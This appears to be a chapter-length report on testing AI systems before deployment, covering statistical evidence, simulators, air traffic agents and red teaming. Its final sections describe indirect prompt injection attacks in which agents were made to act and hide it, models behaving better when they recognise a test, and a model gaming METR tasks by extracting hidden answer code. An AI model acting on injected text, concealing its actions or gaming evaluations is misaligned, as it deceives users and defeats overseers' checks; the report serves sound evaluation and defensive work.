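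- *Superiority to a sober, attentive driver.* The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted, and Waymo says that the number of miles driven by unimpaired people is unknown.

Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, says in Infobae's report that combined figures can understate unusual cases. A system with a low average crash rate can still have a serious weakness in one rare situation. Waymo does not treat the comparison as proof that its cars are safe enough, and says it makes that judgement through a separate process before each release.

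### Using earlier evidence

The pipeline company might already have results from a test rig, or know how the developer's earlier tools performed. Bayesian inference combines such knowledge with the trial results. The company states how probable it considers each possible miss rate (the *prior*), then updates those probabilities as results come in. It can then conclude, for example, that there is a 95% probability that the miss rate is below 1%, which the zero-failure rule cannot establish.

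Few people can justify a probability for every possible miss rate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) therefore uses *conservative Bayesian inference*. Assessors state only the part of the prior they can defend, and the method finds the least favourable result that any prior consistent with it could give. Earlier versions, for systems such as nuclear protection, assumed tests without failures. The 2020 version also handles failures so that it can be applied to driverless cars, which sometimes crash.

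Suppose the company believes with probability θ that its tool misses at most 0.1% of leaks. The least favourable prior puts all of this belief at exactly 0.1%. It puts the rest just above the 1% limit, where a bad tool is hardest to detect. After *n* leaks with no misses, the probability that the tool meets the limit is at least

$$\frac{\theta \times 0.999^n}{\theta \times 0.999^n + (1-\theta)\times 0.99^n}$$

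The number of leaks needed to reach 95% depends heavily on θ:

| Belief before the trial (θ) | Leaks needed with no misses | Months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 326 | 33 |
| 80% | 173 | 17 |
| 90% | 83 | 8 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

The main objection to the method is that a confident company needs no trial at all, as the bottom row shows. Even at 90%, most of the conclusion comes from the prior, since 83 leaks with no misses would by themselves show only that the miss rate is below 3.5%. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about hours of operation. Someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only 1,000 essentially has to believe in the million hours beforehand.

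A good track record can justify some prior belief. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a developer's last *n* tools all met a standard, and nothing else is known, the next one will meet it with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Three successes would justify a θ of 80%, and eight would justify 90%. But confirming that each earlier tool missed at most 0.1% of leaks would have required about 3,000 leaks per tool. The new tool would also have to resemble the old ones closely, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure similarity between software products.

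*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives a more optimistic view, and suggests that high prior confidence could reduce the testing that driverless cars need to a feasible amount. That seems right where the confidence comes from long use of a nearly identical system. For a new tool, the company should show the result under several values of θ, so that readers can see how much it depends on opinion.

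### Errors that make a record look stronger than it is

These calculations don't hold if the company checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look good. Suppose the new tool actually performs the same as the old leak detector. A single test at the 5% level would have a 5% chance of showing a false difference. With five tests at that level, equally spaced as the data accumulate, the chance of at least one false difference rises to about 14%. To avoid this, the company can test once, at a time fixed in advance, or use a stricter level of about 1.6% for each of the five tests. It should still stop the trial at any time if it sees a danger, because stopping for that reason doesn't involve claiming that the tool is safe.

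Treating linked cases as independent has a similar effect. Ten leaks from one corroded section tell the company less than ten from different places, just as repeated scans of one child told the kidney team less than scans of different children. If cases come in groups of size *m* with correlation ρ within each group, *n* cases are worth roughly

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the 299 leaks count as about 100, enough to claim a miss rate below 3% but not below 1%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, model a related problem, in which a failure on one test changes the probability of failure on the next.

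An average over sites or degrees of severity can hide poor performance in one of them. The 68% reduction that IIHS found combines 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles, 35% in San Francisco and a 4% increase in Austin, where the sample was small. On the pipeline, 299 detected leaks might include 280 small ones and 19 ruptures. The company could then claim a miss rate below 1% for all leaks but only below 15% for ruptures, the leaks most likely to kill people.

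The measure of severity must also mean the same thing for both groups being compared. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the driverless vehicle needed a tow, against 159 in which the other vehicle did. Fleet operators tow cars that cannot resume driving on their own, even if the damage is slight. When Jang counted any crash with a tow as serious, reversing crashes appeared about ten times as common among driverless vehicles as among human drivers. Counting only tows of the other vehicle left no reversing crashes.

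Finally, a company might carry a record over from one version to the next, although any change should restart the count, as in a silent trial. If the pipeline tool misses a leak and the developer repairs the fault, the company cannot remove that miss from the record and keep the other 298 leaks. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the system.

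Waymo pools miles from many software and hardware releases because dividing them would leave too few crashes in each group. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the effect of the service as a whole, but it provides little evidence about the newest release. The pipeline company would face the same problem if it updated its tool every six months. Each version would be tested on at most about 60 leaks, so even a perfect record could only show a miss rate below 5%. The company could update less often, or make changes small enough to argue that the earlier evidence still applies, but that argument is another prior that needs its own support.

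### Non-inferiority to the human baseline

Instead of using a fixed limit such as 1%, the company could test whether the tool does about as well as its staff. In a *non-inferiority* test, the tool passes if the whole 95% interval for how much worse it does than the staff lies below a stated margin, Δ.

This is stricter than finding no significant difference. If the tool missed three of 20 leaks and staff missed one, the difference would not be statistically significant, but only because 20 leaks are too few to tell whether the tool is worse.

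Suppose that in a silent trial the tool and the staff independently judge the same 300 leaks. The tool misses 15 (5%) and the staff miss 12 (4%). They have two misses in common, so the tool alone misses 13 leaks and the staff alone miss ten. The tool's miss rate is one percentage point higher, with a 95% interval from 2.1 points lower to 4.1 points higher. The tool therefore passes if the margin is five points but fails if it is three.

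The margin also determines the length of the trial. If the tool and staff are in fact equally good, the number of leaks needed for an 80% chance of passing is about

$$n = \frac{7.85\,d}{\Delta^2}$$

where *d* is the share of leaks that exactly one of them misses. With *d* at 8%, close to the result above, the choices are:

| Margin | Leaks needed | Length of trial | Extra missed leaks a year that the margin allows |
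|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 252 | 2 years | 6.0 |
| 3 points | 698 | 6 years | 3.6 |
| 2 points | 1,570 | 13 years | 2.4 |
| 1 point | 6,280 | 52 years | 1.2 |

Halving the margin makes the trial four times as long, so a company in a hurry has a strong reason to choose a wide margin. If there are 120 leaks a year, staff who miss 4% of them miss about five, while a tool at the edge of a five-point margin would miss about eleven. The company should therefore set the margin before the trial, based on how many extra missed leaks it could justify to the people who live beside the pipe. The trial doesn't show whether matching the staff is good enough.

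Performance can also decline over a series of promotions even if every version passes its test. If each new version only has to come within five points of the previous one, three versions could lose almost 15 points in total. Comparing every version with the original human baseline prevents this, if the company measured that baseline before its staff began to rely on the tool.

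## Stress tests in simulators and test rigs

Even a live trial lasting years would rarely include a rupture during a sensor failure. In a stress test, engineers can create that combination and repeat it hundreds of times. They learn how the tool behaves if the simulator or test rig imitates the real pipe well enough.

### Building a stress test

The engineers start with the harm they want to prevent and work back to its possible causes. The tool could miss a leak, report it too late, close a valve when there is no leak, or close one so fast that the surge breaks the pipe. For each hazard, they ask which conditions could cause it. For example, a pump that starts just as a leak begins might hide the drop in pressure.

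They then write down the operating envelope in measurable terms. The company might propose to use the tool for flows between 200 and 900 cubic metres an hour, with readings no more than ten seconds old. If five such quantities describe the envelope and the engineers divide each into four ranges, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations to test. The engineers record which combinations they have tried so that they can see which remain untested. *Edge Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2026) recommends such coverage measures, along with specialist review, for simulated tests of severe weather and unusual failures. Some runs should test conditions just outside the envelope, where the tool ought to hand the decision back to staff.

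Next, the engineers inject faults into these runs:

| Fault | Example on the pipeline | Mistake it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sensor | Pressure readings from one station stop | The tool treats the missing reading as normal |
| Stuck sensor | A reading stays at its last value | The tool takes it for steady pressure |
| Delay | Flow readings from one station arrive 30 seconds late | The tool compares old flow with new flow and reports a leak |
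| Conflicting readings | Two sensors at the same point disagree | The tool trusts whichever one shows no leak |
| Several faults at once | A power cut stops a pump and two sensors | The tool closes a valve on the evidence of the one sensor left |

Stress tests should include each fault both with and without a leak. Otherwise, a tool that reported a leak whenever a sensor failed could pass every test.

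The run should also continue after the fault ends. When a lost connection returns, a minute of stored readings may arrive at once, and the tool may misclassify the jump as a leak. The log has to show how long the tool took to detect that its data were bad, what it did in the meantime, and when it began to work normally again.

### From replay to real hardware

Engineers can run these tests in three settings:

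| Setting | What responds to the tool's actions | Usual speed | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded data, with faults added | Nothing | Much faster than real time | The consequences of any action |
| Simulator | A model of the pipe | Often faster than real time | Whatever the model omits |
| Hardware in the loop | Real controllers and valve motors, connected to a simulated pipe | Real time | The real pipe, and the people and weather around it |

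Replaying recorded data is enough to show whether the tool can handle a missing reading, but testing what happens after a valve closes requires a simulator. Real hardware adds details that a simulator may leave out, such as a controller that checks for new commands only once a second or a valve motor that sticks.

Speed matters because faults can combine in many ways. With 40 different faults, there are 780 pairs and 9,880 sets of three. At half an hour a run, a test rig running continuously would take 16 days to test the pairs and nearly seven months to test the sets of three. A simulator that runs 50 times faster than real time would finish the sets of three in about four days. It makes sense to search widely in the simulator, then run the worst cases on the rig, along with a random sample of the others to check that the simulator's results match the rig's.

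### Searching for rare failures

Random simulation spends most of its runs on events that the tool handles easily. *Adaptive stress testing* instead uses a learning algorithm to look for the likeliest path to a failure. At each step *t* of a run, the algorithm picks a disturbance $x_t$, such as a noisy reading, a late message or a pump start. It tries to find

$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t)\quad\text{such that the run ends in failure}$$

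where $p(x_t)$ is the probability of that disturbance given what has happened so far. Adding the logarithms ranks the paths in the same order as multiplying the probabilities. After each run the algorithm receives a score, which is higher for likely disturbances and carries a penalty if the tool did not fail. The penalty is smaller if the tool came close to failing, so the algorithm can improve on near misses.

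Suppose the tool misses a leak if both of its pressure sensors fail, and each sensor fails independently in one run in 10,000. It also misses a leak if a pump starts (one run in 50) while a flow reading is late (one in 200). The first path has a probability of one in 100 million and the second one in 10,000, so a successful search for the most likely failure would return the second. Engineers can use that result to decide what to repair first, but not to estimate how often the tool fails overall. A search that finds no failures may have missed the conditions that cause them.

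*Importance sampling* estimates the failure rate. Engineers simulate a rare fault far more often than it occurs, then weight each run to correct for this:

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,f_i$$

Here *n* is the number of runs, $p(x_i)$ is the natural probability of the conditions in run *i*, $q(x_i)$ is their probability in the simulation, and $f_i$ is 1 if run *i* ends in failure and 0 otherwise. Off-policy evaluation uses the same correction for past decisions.

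If a fault occurs naturally once in 10,000 runs and the engineers simulate it once in ten, each run with the fault has a weight of 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001. In 1,000 runs they see 20 failures, all under that fault. The estimated natural failure rate is

$$\frac{20\times 0.001}{1{,}000}=0.00002$$

or 2 in 100,000, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.2 to 3.1. At the natural frequency, they would have needed about a million runs to see 20 failures.

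The estimate is much less certain for runs without the fault. None of the roughly 900 such runs failed, which by the zero-failure rule shows only that fewer than about one in 300 would fail. A single failure among them would have had a weight of about 1.1 and raised the estimate from 2 to 113 in 100,000. The estimate also depends on how common the fault is assumed to be. If the fault actually occurs once in 1,000 runs, the rate of failures with that fault is ten times as high as estimated.

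### Project Bluebird's digital twin

Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS (the UK's main air traffic control provider), the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, applies many of these methods to air traffic control. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's simulator. A *digital twin* is a simulator that takes in data from the real system it represents. This one covers the airspace that the London Area Control Centre manages and draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016. The project uses it to train and test AI agents that direct aircraft.

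The twin can replay past traffic, simulate all of it, or combine the two. In the combined mode, the agent directs simulated aircraft in one or more sectors (blocks of airspace), while aircraft elsewhere follow their recorded paths. The agent therefore receives realistic traffic at the edge of its airspace, and its instructions affect the traffic inside.

Researchers can vary the amount of traffic, the angles at which flight paths cross and the weather. A simulated pilot can respond late or misunderstand an instruction. The agent receives the forecast wind but not the wind that moves the aircraft, and aircraft of the same type climb and descend at different rates. A simulation of a single sector runs about 50 times faster than real time.

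The researchers still have to set up emergencies by hand, including radio failures, loss of cabin pressure and aircraft entering airspace they should not be in. So the automatic generator covers ordinary variation better than the rare events that stress tests are most useful for. Project Bluebird's *BluebirdATC* is an open-source version of the twin, so other groups can add such events themselves.

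### Examining agents as trainee controllers

*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two agents, Hawk and Falcon, on exercises from NATS's five-month basic course for trainee controllers. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from expert interviews and training material. Falcon plans each aircraft's path with an optimisation algorithm.

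As in the real course, developers could practise on about 30 exercises but did not see the exam in advance. The exam consisted of three half-hour simulations. An instructor watched each one and wrote a report, and a separate assessor used the reports to grade four competencies. A candidate must be satisfactory in every competency to pass. The exam left out radio communication and human factors, such as a trainee's resilience after mistakes.

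| Competency | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with neighbouring sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

The safety grades show why a test should record more than rule breaches. Aircraft must stay at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, and according to the assessor's comments, they did so under both agents. A simulator that counted only breaches of this rule would have given both agents a perfect score. But controllers must also *ensure* separation, by giving instructions that keep aircraft apart even if a pilot responds late or the wind changes. Hawk failed to do this six times and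 issued one unsafe instruction. The pipeline company could similarly count the runs in which its tool found a leak only because one particular sensor happened to be working.

Pepper and colleagues describe Hawk's second result as close to a pass. It was close in the number of competencies met, but the one still missing was safety. Hawk's developers had revised it in response to the assessor's first comments, and both rounds appear to have used the same three exercises. As with the repaired kidney model, testing on new cases would better show how much it improved.

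The grading seems reasonably consistent. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 recorded runs, some by trainees and some by agents. Kendall's *W*, which ranges from 0 (no agreement on ranking) to 1 (complete agreement), was 0.64, and the instructors were about as consistent on agents as on trainees. This supports using their grades, although a borderline decision should not rest on one instructor. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes plans to use the same kind of assessment for a newer agent.

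### An agent that ran out of time

In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by CANSO, the trade association for air navigation services, Richard Cannon of NATS explains one of the exam failures. To make the agent respond in real time, the team had to limit how far ahead it could plan. It then reacted quickly but sometimes struggled with long-term planning and teamwork. Cannon, who doesn't name the agent, blames a lack of processing power and considers the underlying design sound.

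He may be right about the cause, but only the agent with the short planning horizon could keep up with the traffic. Faster code or a faster computer would make it a different system, which would need its own test. A simulator that pauses while the agent calculates would have hidden the problem.

The pipeline company should therefore test its tool on the computer it will actually use, under the heaviest load it expects. A rupture can set off dozens of alarms within seconds, and a tool that analyses one alarm in two seconds may need a minute or more for all of them.

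### The live shadow trial planned for 2026

Karp and Iannotta, writing in the magazine *Aerospace America*, describe a trial planned for 2026. An agent would receive live data from the control centre through a one-way link and send instructions only to simulated aircraft in the twin. Researchers would compare its performance with that of the controllers on duty. In preparatory trials, an agent had directed recorded traffic 20,000 to 30,000 feet above London while human controllers handled recorded traffic in the layer above. The Turing Institute called the results "promising", but the article gives no figures.

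In January 2026, *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) still described the live trial as an aim. The team had recently gained access to a live data stream and was developing the twin's ability to use it. As of early October 2026, there appears to be no public report that the trial has taken place.

Unlike in an ordinary silent trial, the agent would have to deal with the consequences of its own instructions. If it turns an aircraft that the real controller leaves alone, the simulated aircraft departs from the real one and the twin calculates the rest of its path. But the comparison with human controllers then becomes partly a comparison between simulated and real flights, and is only as reliable as the twin.

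### Validating the simulator

Keane and colleagues are building an *assurance case* for the twin, a structured argument that links a main claim to the evidence for it. The claim is that the twin is accurate and realistic enough for training and testing agents. Eleven supporting claims fall into four groups:

1. The processed data match the real world.
2. The replay matches the processed data.
3. The predicted flights match the replay.
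4. The twin supports the agents properly, for example by passing on their instructions correctly and measuring their performance.

This order helps to locate errors. If a simulated aircraft is in the wrong place but the replay of the same flight is right, the fault is in the prediction, not the data. Some errors are already known. For example, the twin doesn't support holding patterns, and it treats an instruction to fly faster than a certain speed as one to fly at exactly that speed.

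Two of the published checks compare the twin with the training college's simulator. Instructors suggested that errors below 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically were unlikely to change which aircraft came into conflict. Average errors were well within these limits in all 31 practice exercises. In the three exam exercises, 100%, 97.9% and 92.1% of aircraft stayed within them, and the team checked the rest by hand. These results support the fairness of the exam, but they show only that the twin matches the college's simulator.

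Pepper and colleagues tested the twin on real flights, using descending Boeing 737-800s from a week of traffic in July 2019. The twin's average error was 27% lower for airspeed and 44% lower for rate of descent than that of BADA, a standard industry model. The test is weaker than it could be, because Keane and colleagues give the training period as July to September 2019, which includes the test week. The error in rate of descent was still 566 feet a minute. If an error of that size lasted two minutes, the predicted altitude would be off by more than the 1,000 feet that controllers must keep between aircraft.

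The twin accounts for this uncertainty by simulating a range of plausible descents instead of just one. Keane and colleagues checked the range by comparing how long simulated and real descents took. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions was 0.158, meaning that the shares of simulated and real aircraft that had finished descending were never more than about 16 percentage points apart. They have not set a limit at which such a gap would count as a failure. They do not yet claim that the twin is assured even for training and testing, and they say that operational use would also require a safety case, stricter limits and a search for failure modes.

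Even an incomplete case of this kind is more useful than a single unexplained score. CAPA's *US FAA Administrator* (2026) quotes the head of the US Federal Aviation Administration as saying that three companies' digital twins represent the country's airspace "at about a 96% confidence level". In the quoted remark, he doesn't say what the figure measures, so readers can't tell from it whether the twins are suitable for testing an agent.

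### When a search finds faults in the simulator

Engineers can validate a simulator most thoroughly in ordinary conditions, where they have plenty of records, but stress tests mostly concern conditions where they have few. Keane and colleagues exclude flights with emergencies from the data they use to check the digital twin, so those checks provide no evidence that a simulated aircraft would descend as a real one would after losing cabin pressure.

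A search algorithm makes this problem worse because it is rewarded for any failure, whether the tool or the simulator caused it. Keane and colleagues mention that records sometimes list "descend when ready" as "descend now", which could make a simulated aircraft descend too early. They correct for this by using radar data to measure how long pilots waited. In an uncorrected simulator, a search could keep returning to such cases and report conflicts that would not have happened in the air.

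False failures can easily outnumber real ones. Suppose that, in a million possible runs, the tool really fails in ten and simulator errors produce another 90 apparent failures. If a search found them all, nine out of ten would be false. To identify the false ones, engineers can repeat each failure in a more detailed simulator or on a rig, and ask an experienced operator whether the events are physically possible. They should then fix the simulator and search again, because the false failures may have drawn the search algorithm away from real ones.

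The opposite error, in which the simulator omits a real hazard, is more dangerous. If the simulated pipe never produces a pressure surge, the tool can close valves at any speed without causing damage in the simulation, and no search of the simulator will find the problem. Only a comparison with real equipment or real events can reveal it.

### Simulating a hospital's care pathway

Medical researchers seldom publish simulations of this kind. A *care pathway* is the sequence of tests, referrals and treatments a patient goes through, including the waits between them. An accurate warning may not help a patient if no intensive care bed is free. A simulation of the care pathway can show such effects by varying the number of patients, beds and staff, and the share of alerts that staff follow.

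*In Silico Evaluation of Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Lam, 2026) reports that at least 886 studies developed or evaluated decision-support systems over three decades. At most 26 of them (fewer than 3%) used a simulated care pathway to estimate the system's effects, and those studies seldom looked at effects on staff wellbeing.

These figures count published studies, not products, so they do not show what share of systems reached hospitals without such a test. The search dates from May 2023, and most of the simulation studies appeared after 2019, so the practice may have become more common. A weakness of simulation before release is that nobody yet knows how often staff will follow the advice. Researchers can run the simulation with several assumed rates, then use the measured rate after a trial in advisory mode.

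### What injected faults miss

Zhao and colleagues warn that real incidents may develop slowly, overlap or begin outside a company's own systems. This warning also applies to simulators and rigs. An injected fault usually starts at a set moment, whereas a pressure sensor may drift by 0.1 bar a month. Compressing six months of that drift into a half-hour run produces a change of 0.6 bar in 30 minutes, which the tool may easily detect even if it would have adjusted to the slow drift without raising an alarm. A better test simulates the whole six months at high speed, with the tool's clock running equally fast.

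The probability of combined faults is difficult to estimate because they often share a cause. Two sensors that each fail once in 10,000 runs would fail together once in 100 million if they were independent. If both draw power from the same cabinet, and it floods once in 50,000 runs, they fail together about 2,000 times as often. An importance-sampling estimate that assumed independence would be too low by the same factor. The order of events also matters, since a sensor that fails before a leak gives the tool different data than one that fails during it.

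The simulation does not include external causes. For example, the company that runs the next stretch of pipe may close a valve without warning, or a telephone failure may prevent the control room from reaching a crew. Bluebird's combined mode has a similar limit, because aircraft outside the simulated sectors follow their recorded paths whatever the agent does. Random faults also differ from a deliberate attack, in which somebody chooses the worst combination of faults.

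Records of past incidents and near misses, including those at other companies, can reveal causes missing from the hazard list. Whenever the live pipeline produces an event that surprises the staff, engineers should try to reproduce it in the simulator. If they can't, the simulator leaves something out, and they need to reconsider any earlier test results that depended on the missing part.

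## Red teaming and tests that the system may recognise

In one of the simulator examples, the pipeline tool missed a leak when a pump started while a flow reading was late, which happens by chance in one run in 10,000. Someone who can delay the flow reading only has to wait for the next pump to start, and the same method will probably work again if nobody notices. Attackers look for weaknesses and repeat what works, so how often a fault occurs by chance cannot be used to estimate how often an attacker will cause it.

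### A red-team exercise

The main ways to attack a system like the pipeline tool are to feed it false sensor data, tamper with the records that the developer uses to train it (*poisoning*), or hide instructions in text that it reads (*indirect prompt injection*). Indirect prompt injection affects systems that contain a language model. The model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text, so it may follow an instruction in a contractor's maintenance note as if the control room had written it.

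An exercise might go as follows:

1. The company describes the attacker it has in mind and what that person can see and change. A contractor who writes maintenance notes has different opportunities from an outsider who can only send email. Giving the red team generous access saves it weeks of preparation, but the results then apply to an attacker who has already done that work.
2. It lists the outcomes that must not happen, in terms that the logs can confirm. For example, the tool must not close a valve when there is no leak, or hold back a leak alarm for more than a minute.
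3. It decides how many people will attack, for how long and with what tools. The team records its failures as well as its successes and states what it counts as an attempt. In a contest described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), people attacked 22 language models about 1.8 million times and succeeded about 62,000 times, or 3.4%. The average success rate in the study's own table, which counts user sessions, is 12.7%.
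4. Somebody outside the red team scores the attempts. In that contest, automated judges gave the first verdict, and experts from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) were available to settle appeals.
5. The developer repairs the weaknesses, preferably by limiting what the tool can do and not just by blocking the exact wording of an attack.
6. The team tries the old attacks again, then looks for new ones with full knowledge of the repair. The company also repeats its ordinary tests. A tool that ignores all maintenance notes is safe from instructions hidden in them, but it may report every planned valve test as a leak.

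### The arithmetic of repetition

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 4.9% over ten attempts and 63% over 200. A contractor who planted one doctored note every working day would reach 200 attempts in less than ten months.

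Real attempts are not independent, and measured success rates grow more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for one model, and Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives them for newer ones:

| Model | Success at one attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
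|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

One likely reason is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that attacks succeed 5% of the time on ten tasks out of 100 and never on the other 90. The average success rate is 0.5%, but after 200 attempts on each task an attacker would almost certainly have broken all ten vulnerable tasks and no others, whereas about 63 would have been broken if every task had the average rate. The company still has a problem if one of those ten tasks controls a valve.

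The formula also assumes that the attacker learns nothing from earlier attempts. In practice, a person who has found an attack that works will use it again, and the chance of success on the next attempt may be far above 0.5%.

The company can reduce the risk of a successful attack by detecting failed attempts. If each failed attempt has a one in ten chance of being detected and getting the attacker shut out, an attacker with a 0.5% success rate per attempt has only about a 5% chance of succeeding before being caught, however many attempts they are willing to make. This calculation doesn't hold if the attacker can return under another name.

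### A public contest with 272,000 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest run by Gray Swan, a company that organises public red teaming. Participants competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 language models in 41 invented scenarios. The models worked as agents, which could take actions such as sending messages, changing code or operating a web page.

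In each scenario the attacker controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email or a web page, and tried to make the agent take a particular harmful action. In most scenarios the attacker also had to make the agent's reply hide what had happened. One agent was checking a user's inbox for urgent messages, and a successful attack made it mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave that message out of the summary. The equivalent on the pipeline would be suppressing a leak alarm and then writing a normal-looking shift report.

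The attackers could see the conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to cause. A program checked whether the agent had taken that action, and a language model judged whether the agent's reply concealed it. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, not counting duplicates, and 8,648 succeeded.

Attackers succeeded against every model, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the 37 scenarios counted in these rates, they broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. Participants attacked Claude Opus 4.5 about 12,000 times, or about 324 times per scenario. If each attempt had had an independent 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken it in about 30 scenarios instead of 13, which again suggests that the weaknesses were concentrated in certain tasks.

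The number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so when the contest ended, participants did not seem to be running out of attacks that worked. The researchers then repeated successful attacks, and those against the Claude and GPT models worked again on the same model at least half the time.

An average over 464 people can also hide what the best of them can do. The most versatile attack was a piece of text that, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. One participant produced all 63 versions.

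Dziemian and colleagues caution that their attackers knew more than most real ones would, and that effort was uneven across models and scenarios. Several of the companies whose models were in the contest employ co-authors of the paper, although participants weren't shown the models' names. The study found only a weak relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (a correlation of −0.31 between ability and attack success, not statistically significant). The pipeline company therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be more resistant to attack.

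Newer models resist attacks better on at least some tests. Schneier reports that attackers broke Claude Opus 5 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 16.5% for the most robust model from another developer. He considers prompt injection impossible to prevent in general, though developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026, and has added a three-week bounty for attacks on agent software in the form customers use.

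Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training the model is not enough and developers should also restrict what an agent can do and keep untrusted text away from the part that chooses its actions. On the pipeline, a language model could summarise maintenance notes for staff while the program that recommends closing valves reads only sensor data. An instruction hidden in the notes could still mislead staff, but it could not directly affect the program's recommendations.

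### What a test that finds nothing shows

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about these attacks, discusses a public challenge in which about 6,000 attempts all failed. By the zero-failure rule, that would put the success rate below about 0.05% per attempt, with 95% confidence. Even at a rate of 0.05%, an attacker who made 1,400 independent attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

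The larger problem is that the rule assumes future attempts will resemble past ones. This is reasonable for leaks, which do not adapt to the tool, but a more skilled attacker may try something unlike any of the 6,000 attempts. Willison still advises against deploying a system where a successful injection could cause irreversible damage. A clean result shows only that people with the testers' skill, access and time did not cause any of the listed outcomes in this version.

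The strength of that claim depends on whether the attackers adapted their attacks to the defence. A fixed list contains attacks that worked on some earlier system, and a developer can block all of them without fixing the underlying weakness. Results from such a list can be misleading. In the contest, none of the tested attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time.

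*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) studies attacks designed against a particular defence. Dziemian and colleagues cite it for the finding that such attacks easily get past defences whose designers had reported an attack success rate of zero. The 2025 paper also includes a contest in which people attacked ten models and five defences. The shortest successful attack on each challenge won a prize, so competitors had a reason to keep attacking a defence after somebody had broken it.

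Fixed lists are still an easy way to check that an update has not reopened an old weakness, but they become a problem when they are the only evidence. VentureBeat compared the safety documents that four developers had published for recent models. Anthropic reported how attack success rose over repeated attempts, OpenAI gave a single score against known attacks, and Google published no prompt injection results for the model compared. A buyer can't reliably calculate the risk of 200 attempts from a single score, because the score does not show how unevenly the weaknesses are spread.

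The pipeline company could also test its red team by planting ten weaknesses in a copy of the tool and counting how many the team finds in the time allowed. If the team finds only two, its report of no weaknesses in the real tool is very weak evidence that the tool has none. Finding nine would make the report stronger evidence, although planted weaknesses, like planted faults, may be easier to find than real ones.

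### Systems that recognise a test

Capable models may recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and behave differently as a result. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that models took fewer covert actions when they wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested. A model may therefore do well on a test partly because it recognises the test, and may behave worse in real use.

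A simple leak detector cannot reason about tests, but it can still respond to traces of them, such as the marks that fault-planting software leaves in the data. A language model can detect far more signs of a test, such as events that all start exactly on the hour or maintenance notes that contain no spelling mistakes.

A system can also score well by exploiting the test. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, encountered this when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, METR gives a model over 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. It then estimates the *50% time horizon*, the length of task the model completes half the time.

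GPT-5.6 Sol often looked for a way around the task. In one case it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
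| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

None of these ways of scoring cheating measures how many tasks the model could have solved honestly. Suppose a model solves 50 tasks out of 100 properly, cheats on 30 and fails 20. Its score is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 71% if the evaluators drop the 30 tasks. The 50% figure is too low if the model could have solved some of the 30 without cheating. The 71% figure is fair only if those 30 tasks were no harder than the rest. In METR's case, dropping the attempts that involved cheating also removed all the data for several of the longest tasks.

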